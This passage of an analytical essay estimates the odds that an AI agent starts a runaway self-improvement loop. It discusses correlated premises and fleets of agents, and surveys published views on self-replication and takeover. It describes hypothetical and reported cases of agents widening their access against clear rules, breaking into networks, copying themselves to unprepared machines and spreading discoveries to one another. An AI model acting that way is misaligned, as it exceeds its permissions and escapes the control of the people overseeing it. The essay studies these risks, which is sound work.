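The estimate also depends on how finely we divide the argument. If we split each premise into two and still gave every part a probability of 0.5, the estimate would fall from 1.6% to 0.02%, even though nothing about the agent had changed. People who are unsure tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list of steps can make almost any outcome look very unlikely.

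Shared causes have the opposite effect. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, the model is highly capable and the company careless, and each premise has a probability of 0.9. In the other, each has a probability of 0.1. Taken alone, each premise still has a probability of 0.5. But the chance that all six are true is now:

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

This is 17 times the estimate that assumes independence. Capability is a plausible shared cause, since a better model may find more useful actions, learn more from data and break through more barriers. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same network or institution, so the number of safeguards matters less than what they depend on.

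The truth of one premise can also make another less likely. If agents capable of retraining themselves also recognise the danger of doing so, as Salib expects, the agents that could start the loop are the most likely to refuse. A company may also watch its most capable agents most closely. In these cases, the true figure could be well below 1.6%. A sound estimate therefore uses the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true.

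### One chance in a million

Small probabilities can add up when there are many agents. If each of a million independent agents has a one-in-a-million chance of starting the loop, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

This example is also an illustration, and its answer depends on whether the agents' chances of starting the loop are independent. Suppose all the agents run on the same model, and the one-in-a-million chance is the chance that the model has a flaw that would make every agent start the loop. The chance that at least one agent starts it is then still one in a million, but if one does, they all do. Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. They share models, but their tasks and permissions differ, and the message board in the Hugging Face case shows how one agent's discovery can spread to others.

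Even in the first calculation, the 63% is only the chance that a loop starts. The loop may not grow after that, and most attempts might end after one or two turns.

Showing that the chance is as low as one in a million would also be very hard. If a company runs n independent agents and sees no incident, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs would show that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the company would need three million clean runs, under the same conditions as real use and with monitoring that missed nothing.

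### Published judgements

People who expect rapid self-improvement mostly expect it in AI laboratories. Mowshowitz thinks the loop could run there without people within a year. If it does, he expects it to go badly and probably to kill everyone, though he adds that the laboratories could stop, the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR studied Anthropic and found no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion, and that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

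Von Wendt and colleagues call their story plausible under its assumptions and believe it would end in human extinction. Naam is much more sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, because agents do worse at real work than the charts imply. Tom's Hardware concludes that small self-replicating models are not a practical threat today. Zhou and Freeman agree that such models do not exist yet but think they may be only months away.

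Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for the whole loop. They accept that AI can help to improve AI but argue that this feedback need not run away, because computing power, data, experiments and human decisions can all limit it. They also treat each stage of a catastrophe as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Their caution is justified, since showing that an agent can break into a network does little to show whether people could later remove the agent.

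In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of AI risks, Grey and Segerie (2025) explain why some researchers want to prioritise even unlikely disasters. If a disaster is permanent, nobody can learn from it and do better next time. This is a reason to take precautions against the whole loop, but it does not make the loop any more likely.

None of these sources estimates the probability that an agent with one narrow task would start the loop and keep it growing. Estimates for AI laboratories don't apply, because people there choose to run the loop and pay for it. Estimates of extinction from AI don't apply either, because they include many other routes to extinction, and extinction requires much more than a growing loop. Any percentage for a narrow agent would therefore rest mostly on guesses about premises 4 to 6.

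### What should change an estimate

Some observations should raise an estimate considerably:

- A model small enough for cheap devices copies itself to machines that nobody prepared for the purpose, and the copies do the same.
- Agents take control of a network like Zero Energy while a capable security team is defending it.
- A deployed agent with its normal safeguards widens its access despite a clear rule against doing so, then uses that access to improve itself.
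- An agent's gains keep growing for several rounds after its developer stops supplying better models.

Estimates should fall if small models keep improving through 2027 but still can't complete the copying process. They should also fall if companies closely monitor millions of ordinary runs and find almost no attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, or if agents in controlled tests leave useful data alone once they have a clear rule. Another break-in during a test without safeguards should change an estimate of the strong conclusion much less, because several models have already shown they can break in under those conditions.
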